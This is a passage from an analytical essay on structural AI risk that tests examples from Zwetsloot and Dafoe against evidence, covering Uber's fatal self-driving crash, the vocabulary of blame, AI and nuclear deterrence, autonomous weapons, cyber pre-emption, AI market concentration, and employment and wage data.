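They had also received warnings. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) describes an email that Robbie Miller, an operations manager, sent to executives five days before the crash. Miller wrote that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February and that some drivers did not seem properly trained. The records Uber gave the NTSB suggested a less serious problem, with 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode over about 18 months, in most of which another vehicle had hit the test car. Still, Miller had identified the weakness in driver supervision that contributed to Herzberg's death.

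The crash is therefore best described as a case in which people acted under pressure but were still at fault, as was the company. This description fits the managers better than Vasquez, since nothing suggests that competition made her watch television. It also depends partly on anonymous employees' accounts of the pressure.

Uber's next steps suggest that the managers could have resisted that pressure. When the unit resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, monitored drivers' attention and kept Volvo's emergency brakes on. Its engineers had solved the radar problem by changing a frequency. In an Uber simulation, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber did all this without waiting for its competitors, so the case is a weak example of structural risk by the single-actor test. But caution limited the testing, because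 the cars now drove at no more than 25 miles per hour on a one-mile loop.

### Does "structural" sound more innocent than "accident"?

Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, added a statement to the report saying the crash "was not an accident", because it was predictable and avoidable. Krueger has the same complaint about how people discuss catastrophic AI risks. He expects developers to deploy dangerous systems recklessly or negligently, and thinks calling the result an accident absolves them. He also thinks "misuse" is the wrong word, because almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He thinks most people are just selfish enough to accept some risk of catastrophe in return for a large personal benefit.

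Rohin Shah replied that "structural" sounds even more innocent. To him, it suggests that the structure was at fault and no particular person or organisation was. Krueger conceded that this was a good point, but worried that if blame is stressed, people might conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

Others in the discussion disagreed about what "accident" implies. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that a US presidential commission investigated "the accident at Three Mile Island", a nuclear power station, and still assigned plenty of blame. Seb Farquhar suggested that Krueger was describing harms that people cause negligently but not intentionally, which lie between accident and misuse. When another commenter proposed "recklessness" as a label, Rob Bensinger objected that researchers who don't feel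 reckless would assume it didn't apply to them.

A commenter on Clarke and Whittlestone's post suggested using the law's levels of fault instead. The last column of the table applies them to a developer whose AI system injures someone.

| Level of fault | What the person knew | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Aimed at the harm | Built the system to injure people |
| Oblique intent | Knew that the harm would follow as a side effect | Knew it would injure someone but wanted the profit |
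| Recklessness | Knew there was a chance of harm | Knew it might injure someone and released it anyway |
| Negligence | Should have known there was a chance | Skipped the test that would have revealed the danger |
| Accident | Could not have been expected to know | Tested it properly and found nothing |

This ladder separates what someone knew from the pressure they were under, while the terms "accident" and "structural" obscure both. If Uber's managers knew how many drivers had used their phones, they knew that a lone driver might be distracted. That would make them reckless by the commenter's definition, but American criminal codes typically set a higher standard, requiring the risk to be substantial and unjustifiable. A manager could argue that the risk was justified because testing self-driving cars will eventually save lives.

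Competitive pressure is a weak defence in law. The defence of duress usually requires a threat of violence, so fear of losing customers or a bonus would not count. Pressure matters more in everyday moral judgement, where an engineer who might lose their job for refusing an order has a better excuse than an executive who could have given a different order.

The ladder also complicates the idea of harm without a culprit. In the Safe/Fast game, each firm knows that being Fast creates a hazard for the other, so neither can call the resulting harm an accident. Both are at least reckless, unless competition justifies the risk. The heads of AI companies who speak of competitive pressure have also publicly warned about the dangers of what they are building, so they could hardly say afterwards that they had no way of knowing. A structural harm is more likely to be blameless when nobody could reasonably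 have foreseen how it would happen, as might be the case with hoarding after an accurate harvest forecast.

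## Have the nuclear, autonomous-weapons and cyber examples held up?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote about Uber's fatal crash after it happened, but their three security examples were largely predictions. In each one, AI gives armed forces a new ability, governments learn of it, and the fear of acting too late pushes even cautious governments to take risks. Evidence that the technology has improved supports only the first of these steps.

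### Why a defensive state might strike first

A second-strike capability is a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. If two rivals both have one, neither can attack without expecting devastation in return. States protect their missiles by hiding them in submarines, moving them on trucks or burying them in hardened silos. Zwetsloot and Dafoe reported that analysts worried AI would process sensor data well enough to track the hidden ones. A government that feared losing its missiles might then escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. *Against racing to AGI* raised the same worry in 2025, and added that autonomous weapons might quickly knock out the systems leaders use to command their nuclear forces.

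We can adapt the calculation about mobilising in 1914 to show how tracking could matter. Suppose a government again loses 100 units if its rival moves first and nothing if peace holds. If it strikes first, it loses 95, because most of the rival's missiles survive and the rival retaliates with them. It then does better to wait unless it thinks the rival's attack is more than 95 per cent likely. If AI helps it destroy most of those missiles, so that it loses only 40 by striking first, the threshold falls to 40 per cent. If both governments have this ability, each also has to worry that the other's threshold has fallen.

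If a government's missiles are exposed but it can't find its rival's, striking first would not spare it from retaliation. It has more reason to scatter its missiles, build more of them or prepare to launch them at the first warning of an attack. These steps can also make a crisis more dangerous, because a false alarm could start a war or the rival could mistake the preparations for the beginning of an attack.

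The best evidence for the mechanism would be a crisis in which a government escalated because it feared AI had exposed its missiles. No such crisis is publicly known. We can still check whether AI can find the missiles and whether governments have changed how they protect them.

### Can AI find a submarine?

Radar hardly works under water, so navies mostly listen for submarines. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that only low-frequency sound travels far through the sea, and that the sea distorts it. Commercial shipping is also making the background noise louder. Nuclear-powered submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other.

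In the most plausible version of the threat, AI would help find submarines by combining faint clues from many sources, including sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, satellite radar that might pick up wakes, and fleets of underwater drones.

Sanchez, in *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, a seminar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined the main technologies that might detect nuclear-powered ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs). Sanchez found that quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors would not overcome the limits navies face now, and that satellites and lasers would need advances far beyond anything plausible in the foreseeable future. The most promising method was using AI to pick out a submarine's sound from passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal, but the unclassified research suggested gradual progress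 even there. Sanchez (2026) reached the same view in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, judging it highly unlikely that a threat to these submarines would appear in the coming decades.

Gradual progress matters little because an attacker has to find every submarine. Suppose ten are at sea and the attacker has an independent 20 per cent chance of finding and sinking each one. If AI doubles this to 40 per cent, the expected number of survivors falls from eight to six, but the chance of sinking all ten is still only about one in 10,000. For a 95 per cent chance of sinking them all, the attacker would need about a 99.5 per cent chance against each. This calculation would overstate the fleet's safety if one new sensor exposed every submarine at once, because the attacker's chances against each would no longer be independent.

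The submarines' owners can also respond. Winter-Levy mentioned jamming the sensors and playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Russia and China could use their own sensor networks to guard the nearby waters where their submarines usually operate. A simpler idea, which the political scientist James Fearon credits to a colleague, is to put missile submarines in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where no enemy navy can follow.

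*Statement for the Record* (Erickson, 2026), submitted to a US congressional commission, is less reassuring about the American position. Erickson writes that the US Navy's undersea advantages are eroding and that China is developing layered submarine detection, particularly within the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. This affects American submarines that would fight near Taiwan more than those that carry nuclear missiles. Stefanick (2025) points out that the missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific, so an enemy would struggle even to begin the search. The German broadcaster DW reports that Western military experts also doubt that a new Chinese detection system that uses AI is an immediate threat.

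China's own submarines are easier targets. According to *Is the Hunt Back On?*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, China keeps one of its six missile submarines on patrol at a time, and they are about a hundred times noisier than American or Russian ones. With only one submarine at sea, raising the chance of detection from 20 to 40 per cent doubles the chance of destroying everything on patrol. Better tracking can therefore matter a great deal to a country with a small, noisy fleet, even if it matters very little to one with a large, quiet fleet.

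### Missiles on trucks and in silos

Mobile launchers used to seem almost as hard to find as submarines. Analysts relied heavily on the example of the 1991 Gulf War, when American pilots had great difficulty hunting Iraqi Scud launchers. In June 2025 Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 Iranian launchers, a third of Iran's pre-war force. Earlier that month Ukraine had attacked Russian bombers with small drones hidden in cargo trucks. Experts estimated that the attack damaged or destroyed up to 70 per cent of Russia's operational strategic bombers.

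CSIS used a model by the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang to estimate how many Chinese intercontinental missiles would survive an American first strike.

| Chinese missiles | Expected to survive |
|---|---|
| In silos, 2025 | None |
| In silos, 2035 | At most 2 or 3 |
| On mobile launchers in the 2030s, with China on high alert | At most 22 launchers, with fewer than 30 working warheads |

Very few of China's mobile missiles would survive a strike in peacetime, when they are in their garrisons. China therefore has a strong reason to move its launchers out early in a crisis, even if it has no intention of attacking. American officials might not be able to tell this from preparations for an attack. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had this kind of pressure in mind.

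The CSIS analysis, however, attributes this weakness mostly to China's decisions about what to build and to highly accurate American weapons, rather than to AI. It also does not credit AI with the Israeli and Ukrainian successes, which depended on long secret preparation. Ukraine spent 18 months planning its operation, and Israel smuggled drones into Iran. AI might improve the surveillance that finds launchers on the road, but the model does not separate AI's contribution from that of better satellites or spies. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* says only that widespread sensors, AI and precise conventional weapons together "may" endanger mobile missiles.

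Even a favourable estimate would not make an attack on China look safe, because thirty surviving warheads could still devastate American cities. The United States would also have to keep many of its warheads in reserve against Russia. Its conventional cruise missiles can't reach the silos deep inside China, and it could not count on controlling the sky long enough to hunt launchers.

Fearon adds a more general difficulty in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. A disarming strike involves thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation under real conditions. An AI system could calculate the strike's chances of success, but leaders would have no good way to check the calculation. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who appeared on 80,000 Hours with Winter-Levy, asked whether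 a president would trust an AI system to have located all of China's nuclear weapons.

Ukraine's attack on the bombers also gives some indirect evidence about escalation. Russia lost part of its nuclear-capable force and did not respond with a nuclear weapon. It still had its submarines and land-based missiles, so the attack did not put it in the position Zwetsloot and Dafoe described. A country with only one kind of delivery system might react differently.

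### Why did China build hundreds of silos?

China has made the clearest recent change in how a nuclear power protects its missiles. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 warheads and has been building 320 silos in three northern desert areas since March 2020. It is also building 30 silos elsewhere for older liquid-fuelled missiles. Silos are easy to find, so they help China retaliate mainly if it fires the missiles before enemy warheads arrive.

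The US Department of Defense thinks China is preparing to launch after its sensors detect an attack but before the missiles land. According to Breaking Defense (2025), the department's 2025 report states that China has probably loaded more than 100 of the new silos and very likely means them for this kind of "early warning counterstrike". In a 2021 exercise that Kristensen and colleagues describe, a Chinese missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes. Its commander ordered a launch from where it stood instead of trying to escape. The account does not specify whether the battalion had nuclear or conventional missiles.

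Launching on warning leaves leaders only minutes to decide whether an alarm is real. If China adopted this policy because it feared AI-assisted tracking, that would be good evidence for one part of the nuclear example. But Kristensen and colleagues are not convinced that China has changed its formal policy. They also found no sign of widespread missile loading in commercial satellite images, though this does not prove that the silos are empty.

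They think China built the silos to protect its ability to retaliate, overcome missile defences, balance its mobile missiles with others, respond to improvements in foreign arsenals and gain prestige. They don't list AI as a reason. China's fear of losing its missiles is also much older than recent AI. CSIS's *How is China Modernizing its Nuclear Forces?* notes that China was expanding underground shelters for its weapons in the mid-1980s, and that further changes followed American precision strikes in the 1991 Gulf War.

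AI has nevertheless entered the Chinese debate. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, surveyed Chinese writing on the subject in 2025. Some Chinese analysts argue that American use of AI threatens China's ability to retaliate, and that China must make its missiles more mobile and better able to penetrate defences. Others doubt this, pointing out that drones with conventional explosives can't easily destroy reinforced silos, and that no country could deploy enough underwater drones to watch the relevant stretches of sea. Some Chinese experts therefore have the fear Zwetsloot and Dafoe described, but these writings don't show that it has led the government to change its forces.

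### What a large lead in AI could change

Most of the reassuring assessments assume that the defender has time to adapt. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* disputes this, arguing that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. A country with a large lead might then quickly build enough sensors and weapons to make a disarming strike realistic, while its rival struggled to build countermeasures. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, estimates that this could take two to five years once the lead was large enough.

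On this argument, the speed of production matters as much as the quality of any one sensor. A search with a million underwater drones may be too expensive now but affordable if costs fall tenfold. The attacker would still need to supply, maintain and communicate with the drones, some of them in hostile waters. The defender could build decoys, which might also become cheaper. Fearon thinks factories and military organisations would slow even a country with brilliant AI-designed weapons, because people would have to agree on thousands of practical decisions before anyone could use the weapons.

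A weapon might also cause a crisis before it worked. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the same collection, stresses that governments act on what they believe about a rival's technology. If Chinese leaders thought the United States would soon be able to destroy their missiles, they might act early even if American engineers knew the plan was impossible. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely, but thinks mutual fear in an intense crisis is a more serious danger. So Sanchez's findings about sonar lower the risk only as far as governments accept them.

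The nuclear example is untested. Its technical premise has little support for quiet submarines in the open ocean and somewhat more for Chinese launchers, but the launchers' weakness has other causes. China is improving its ability to retaliate, which is consistent with the mechanism, but there is no clear evidence that AI is the reason.

### Autonomous weapons and Robert Work's condition

Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, knew that such weapons could cause accidents. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, he thought the United States would adopt them only if its adversaries did and it was at a disadvantage "because they're operating at machine speed". Like a firm in the assurance problem, someone with this view prefers mutual restraint but won't hold back alone.

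To confirm the prediction, we would need a government that had been reluctant to use autonomous weapons and adopted them because an adversary had gained an advantage from them. A rise in drone spending would not be enough. Many drones have a human pilot, and an army may buy autonomous ones because they are useful, whatever its enemy does.

Machine speed already mattered in some kinds of combat. Warships have carried automatic guns against incoming missiles since the 1980s, because no crew could aim quickly enough. But the navies that bought them were responding to fast missiles, not to an adversary's autonomous weapons. Work's prediction covers a wider range of targets, including people and vehicles, which are harder for software to identify than a missile flying straight at a ship.

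The war in Ukraine is the largest test so far. Dasdan cites it as an example of competitive pressure because Russia and Ukraine both rapidly increased their production and use of drones despite international talks about governing such weapons. The pressure is real, but much of the growth has been in drones that a person flies by remote control, so an army can greatly escalate drone warfare without letting software choose targets.

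Jamming gives both armies a stronger reason to adopt some autonomy. A pilot steers a drone over a radio link, which the enemy can disrupt in the last seconds before impact. Suppose a remote-controlled drone has a 20 per cent chance of hitting its target under jamming, and software that takes over when the link fails raises this to 50 per cent. To achieve 100 hits, an army would need 500 ordinary drones but only 200 with the software, so it could pay two and a half times as much for each drone with the software without spending more in total.

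In this calculation, the army benefits from the software even if all of its enemy's drones have human pilots, because the pressure comes from the enemy's jamming. The software has to work when the pilot can no longer communicate with the drone, but it doesn't have to react faster than a person. This is still a structural explanation in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, because competition makes autonomy more attractive, but it differs from the one Work gave.

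It is also unclear whether both sides would prefer to give up drones together. Fearon observes that drones helped Ukraine hold back Russian advances. Ukraine might therefore do worse in a war without drones, where Russia's larger army would count for more. If so, the drone war is not a prisoner's dilemma between the two governments, although many soldiers and civilians might be safer under a ban.

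American policy permits autonomous weapons whether or not an adversary uses them first. The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's directive on these weapons requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review certain weapons before development and again before use. A person can exercise that judgment when choosing the area and the type of target, without approving each attack. The policy therefore lets commanders use more autonomy as the technology improves.

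Later in 2023 the department announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of inexpensive autonomous systems within two years. Officials said they wanted to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. This is good evidence that rivalry affects American choices, although the two countries were competing on numbers more than on reaction speed. A vehicle can also be called autonomous because it navigates by itself, even if a person still decides whether to attack.

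Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The talks work by consensus, so a state that expects to gain from these weapons can block an agreement. The General Assembly has also passed non-binding resolutions calling for more work on the subject. Even if states agreed on a treaty, compliance would be hard to verify. A software change could let a drone attack without a pilot's approval, and an inspector could not see that change from outside.

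Rivals can still agree on limits for the most dangerous decisions. The Jamestown Foundation notes that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries can still use AI to process warnings and suggest responses. A leader who has five minutes to decide may depend heavily on those suggestions, so pressure for speed could reduce human control without either country breaking the agreement.

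Work's prediction is partly confirmed. Rivalry is pushing armed forces towards more autonomy, and the UN talks have not removed the pressure. But jamming and the wish for greater numbers explain much of the recent demand, and both would apply even if no adversary operated at machine speed. There is also no evidence in the cases above that a particular government would have held back if its rival had done the same.

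### Why break into a rival's network before a crisis?

The cybersecurity dilemma comes from a 2017 book of that name by Ben Buchanan, a scholar of cyber conflict. A government that wants to be able to disable an enemy's radar or power grid in wartime usually has to prepare well in advance, because its hackers need time to get in, learn how the system works and keep their access secret. It may also break into foreign networks for defensive reasons, to find out what attacks its rival is planning.

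If the rival finds the intruders, it can't easily tell which purpose they have, because the access that lets them copy files may also let them disrupt the network later. The rival may therefore assume the worst and break into the other country's networks in return, which confirms that country's original fears. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought AI could strengthen this pressure if it helped attackers more than defenders, and that it could also make governments escalate faster in a crisis.

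Governments do prepare in this way. In February 2024 US security agencies warned that Chinese state hackers had broken into American infrastructure networks so that they could disrupt them in a crisis or war. The hackers had kept access to some networks for at least five years. Those long intrusions began well before AI recently got better at finding software flaws, so AI can't have started the practice.

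*Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* reports that the American government acknowledged that it too had used cyber operations, in its 2025 operation against Iranian nuclear facilities and against Venezuela in January 2026. Both cases show that a state may combine cyber capabilities with other pressure or force. They are not good evidence for the cybersecurity dilemma, because the United States was much stronger than its opponents and did not need to fear that they would disable its forces first.

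To support the AI version of the dilemma, investigators would have to show that a government entered a rival's network because it feared losing an advantage, and that AI added to the fear or made the intrusion possible. Internal documents or officials' testimony could show this. A sharp rise in state intrusions during a period of tension might help, if investigators could rule out ordinary spying.

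In the Jamestown Foundation's survey, researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology argue that an AI-assisted cyberattack might paralyse nuclear systems before the victim could work out who was responsible. Leaders might then feel pressure to launch while they still could, especially if they had a policy of launching on warning. Other Chinese writers expect AI to help defenders find and repair weaknesses, so attackers and defenders would keep responding to each other's improvements.

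Fearon suggests that cyber penetration might even make governments more cautious. A commander who suspects that an enemy is inside the army's networks can't be sure that a complicated attack will work. If both sides have this doubt, both have a reason not to start a war. But if one side found all the intruders in its own systems and disabled its opponent's systems, it would have a stronger reason to attack, at least until the opponent recovered.

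### What the 2026 software figures measure

AI has greatly increased the number of known software flaws. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, by the French technology site Clubic (2026), reports more than 100,000 flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck credits most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent.

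If attackers exploited 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws in both years, the number exploited still rose, from fewer than 700 of those recorded in 2025 to about 1,400 of those recorded in 2026. The comparison is rough because attackers may begin to use a flaw long after it is recorded. It suggests that the rise in discoveries has come with more exploitation, but it does not establish whether AI has helped attackers more than defenders.

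Maintainers are fixing software flaws much more slowly than AI is finding them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, by Infosecurity Magazine (2026), describes VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4 per cent of the total was marked as fixed. Some reports may have been too recent for maintainers to have fixed the flaws, so the share fixed could eventually be much higher.

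None of these figures measures pre-emption between states. The total counts flaws that somebody has recorded, often to get them repaired. The exploitation rate combines attacks by criminals and government hackers, and it depends on someone noticing the attack, so it might not include a secret intrusion by a skilled intelligence agency. Governments can also enter networks with stolen passwords or an insider's help, without exploiting a new flaw. Even from a confirmed state intrusion, we would learn little about motive, which distinguishes the cybersecurity dilemma from spying or aggression.

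The speed of repair could still affect how early a government wants to break in. Suppose an intruder has a 95 per cent chance of keeping access through each month. Its chance of still having access after a year is about 54 per cent, so entering long before a crisis may be worthwhile. If AI-assisted repair cuts the monthly chance to 70 per cent, the chance after a year falls to about 1 per cent. The intruder would then gain little by entering early unless it could keep finding new ways in.

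Slow repair therefore fits Buchanan's explanation of early penetration better than fast repair does. But faster repair might create a new danger, because a government that expected to lose its access within days could be tempted to use it while it still had it. To tell which effect is stronger, we would need to know how long state intruders keep their access and what they do when they are about to lose it.

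The cyber example is untested. State hackers do enter rival networks before a crisis, and AI is finding flaws much faster than maintainers repair them. No one yet knows whether AI has made governments more willing to break into each other's networks out of fear, or to escalate when they discover an intrusion.

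## Have the market, jobs and privacy examples held up?

The economic examples from 2019 are easier to check than the security ones, because governments publish figures on jobs and pay but keep their network intrusions secret. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that AI could lead to monopolies if it brings increasing returns to scale, to job losses if it makes capital more attractive to buy than labour, and to less privacy if it makes data easier to collect, distribute and sell. Someone can profit from a monopoly, a smaller payroll or a detailed customer profile, whereas nuclear war would be a disaster for everyone.

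### Does AI favour the largest companies?

A business has increasing returns to scale if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output, so its average cost falls as it grows. AI developers have increasing returns because they pay for training before they have any customers, and serving each additional customer costs little. *AI and the Economy* (2026) concludes that industries that rely heavily on AI tend to become more concentrated than others.

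Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and is out of date after a year. Serving each customer for that year costs another $20. A company with 10 million customers spends $120 on each of them, while one with 100 million spends $30. If the larger company charges less than $120, the smaller one can't match its price without losing money.

Training costs have grown quickly. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites Dario Amodei's April 2024 estimate that a leading model cost about $100 million to train, models then in development would cost about $1 billion, and a single run might cost $5 to 10 billion by 2025 or 2026. Good data and talented researchers are also scarce. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) also points out that most people go to one assistant for everything, so a small company may find few customers even if its specialised model is the best in its field.

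But a leader is safe only while catching up is expensive. If a rival could train a comparable model for $100 million, it would need only 10 million customers to bring its cost down to $30 per customer. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that each extra dollar spent on training has been buying less of an advantage over open models, which anyone can download and run. It also argues that the big developers' data advantage is largely illusory, since most of the text they train on comes from the public internet. That argument applies less to the conversations a popular assistant collects from its own users.

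The market for access to language models became less concentrated as training costs rose, the opposite of what the 2019 prediction would lead us to expect. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) measures concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. The index fell from 4,558 at the start of 2023 to about 2,090 three years later. OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 per cent, and the Chinese company DeepSeek went from nothing to 13 per cent within 18 months.

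The market is still far from open to everyone, since the four largest companies hold 81 per cent of it. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* calls the market moderately concentrated. That fits the standard US competition authorities used until 2023, when the threshold for high concentration was 2,500 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They then lowered it to 1,800, and by that standard the market is still highly concentrated. There are also signs of the cost advantage that Zwetsloot and Dafoe had in mind. When training costs double, prices rise by only about 35 per cent, apparently because developers spread the cost over more users.

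Competition is weaker among the companies that supply AI developers. Nvidia sells most of the chips developers use for training, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google own much of the cloud computing they rent. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) describes how hard it is for customers to change equipment. A company with a working cluster of Nvidia chips faces high costs even in moving to Nvidia's next generation. Developers can therefore compete fiercely for users while all depending on the same supplier. But Nvidia led in graphics chips and the software for them long before language models became popular, so its position is not clear evidence that AI creates monopolies.

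Some companies that use AI rather than develop it may find it easier to stay small. Firms do many jobs internally because finding suppliers, negotiating and writing contracts takes time and money. *Photons = Tokens* argues that AI lowers these costs, which would let a small firm buy in services that only a large one could once afford to organise. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, sees a similar possibility. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports a speech in which he said that AI could become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity" if developers keep competing, or enrich the owners of a handful of companies if they don't. According to *US* (2026), by the news agency IANS, he also said in the speech that competition has kept access fairly broad so far. The best open-weight models are only some months behind the leading models, which limits what the leading developers can charge.

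The monopoly prediction has therefore not come true among developers, but it still could if training costs outgrow what most of them can raise. A monopoly also wouldn't be bad for everyone. In the example above, one company could serve 100 million people for $3 billion a year, while ten companies with 10 million customers each would spend $12 billion in total. Customers are worse off only if the monopolist keeps the savings and raises its prices, or stops improving its product. A regulator who broke up a dominant developer might lower prices, but might also speed up the race to AGI, as in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model.

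Calling a monopoly unintended would be odd, since companies try hard to win their markets and tell investors so. US law allows a company to become a monopoly by selling a better product, but not to keep its position by shutting rivals out. Increasing returns can explain how a company got so large, but someone has to decide to use contracts that stop customers from buying elsewhere.

### When a machine takes over a task

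*Automation and New Tasks*, a 2019 paper by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, treats a job as a bundle of tasks. When a machine takes over some of them, employers need fewer people to make the same amount, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. But the product also becomes cheaper, so customers may buy more of it or spend the savings on something else, and both create work. New technology can also create tasks that nobody did before, such as checking what an AI system has written.

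Suppose making a product takes ten tasks and people do each for £10, so the product costs £100. AI takes over three tasks for £4 each. The cost falls to £82, of which £70 is wages. If the lower price raises sales by half, the firm's wage bill rises to £105 for every £100 it used to pay. Workers as a group earn more, although their share of the cost has fallen from 100 to 85 per cent.

Now suppose AI does the same three tasks for £9.50 each. The employer still has a reason to use it, but the product only falls to £98.50, so sales will hardly change and the wage bill falls by almost 30 per cent. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such inventions "so-so technologies" because they are good enough to replace people but don't make anyone much richer. Workers may therefore have more to fear from mediocre AI than from excellent AI, at least as long as they have other tasks to do.

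The jobs example does well on the single-actor test. An employer that refused to use AI would protect only its own staff, and perhaps not even them if cheaper competitors took its customers.

### Are 1.5 million jobs missing because of AI?

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected from its growth before the pandemic. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the shortfall comes from workers whom employers never hired, rather than from workers who lost their jobs.

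The researchers warn that AI may not explain the whole gap. Interest rates rose, and many companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The estimate also depends on the chosen trend. Extending the 2005–2019 growth trend gave 33.4 million jobs, while the actual number was about 31.9 million. If white-collar employment was going to grow about two-thirds of a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019 for reasons unrelated to AI, there would be no gap.

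Better evidence comes from comparing workers whom AI affects to different degrees. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen did this in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), using records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The calculation controls for shocks that hit a whole firm, so a company that stopped all hiring because of high interest rates would not by itself produce this result. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI does the work instead of helping people do it, as the task theory predicts.

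*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, also found that new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI were 5 percentage points less likely to have a job at first. Their earnings fell by 13 per cent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, did not find an effect in the summer of 2026. Unemployment among recent graduates was not unusually high for the season, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people who had no degree. Including people who had stopped looking for work but still wanted a job added nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either.

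These results conflict less than they seem to. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a café counts as employed, and one who goes back to university doesn't count as unemployed. Fairlie and Wu's main comparisons also cover graduates in all subjects. If a fifth of graduates studied the most exposed subjects and their employment rate fell by 5 percentage points, the rate for all graduates would fall by only 1 point, which a household survey could easily miss.

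The evidence on pay is harder to interpret. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations. They found no effect on employment, but a 6.7 per cent decline in real wage growth where people used AI most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead found fewer jobs and little change in pay. The employment results may differ because an average for a whole occupation can hide losses among its youngest workers. The decline in wage growth was largest for the lowest-paid workers, whose pay had risen unusually fast just after the pandemic, so part of the decline may be unrelated to AI.

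### A smaller share of a growing income

International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. If this continues, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which the share is below half. The share fell because profits grew faster than pay, which does not mean that workers earn less than before. In the task example too, workers' share fell even when they earned more.

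Most of the decline also came before modern AI. On another measure, which covers businesses outside farming, workers received 66.2 per cent of income in late 1960 and 53.7 per cent in early 2026 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). The share had mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010, so at least nine of the 12.5 percentage points were lost before people began using chatbots at work. Economists disagree about how much of the long decline to attribute to automation, to workers' weaker bargaining power and to changes in how businesses record their income, according to *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (International Business Times, 2026).

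Productivity figures count against mass replacement of workers, but they can't rule out the losses among young people that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found. Output per hour grew 2.1 per cent over the year to the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, believes the gains so far predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*). But even if AI had made all 1.5 million missing jobs unnecessary without reducing output, output per hour would be only about 1 per cent higher, because the United States has about 160 million employees. That increase would be spread over several years, so ordinary ups and downs would hide it.

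The jobs prediction is partly confirmed. AI has probably left some young people without a first job in occupations whose work it does best, but there is little sign so far of a similar effect on workers in general. Barr likewise sees "relatively little displacement" up to now, and some evidence that AI is adding jobs.

Employers and shareholders have meanwhile done well, with corporate profits at a record share of income, whereas in the hockey match every team would be better off with helmets. Everyone could lose if people without jobs cut their spending so much that businesses lost more in sales than they saved in wages. Employers could let this happen because each would bear only a tiny part of the sales lost through its own job cuts. Record profits suggest that the economy is far from that point. The harm falls mostly on people who have no say in the decision, like the outsiders who made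 the formal definition of structural risk awkward.

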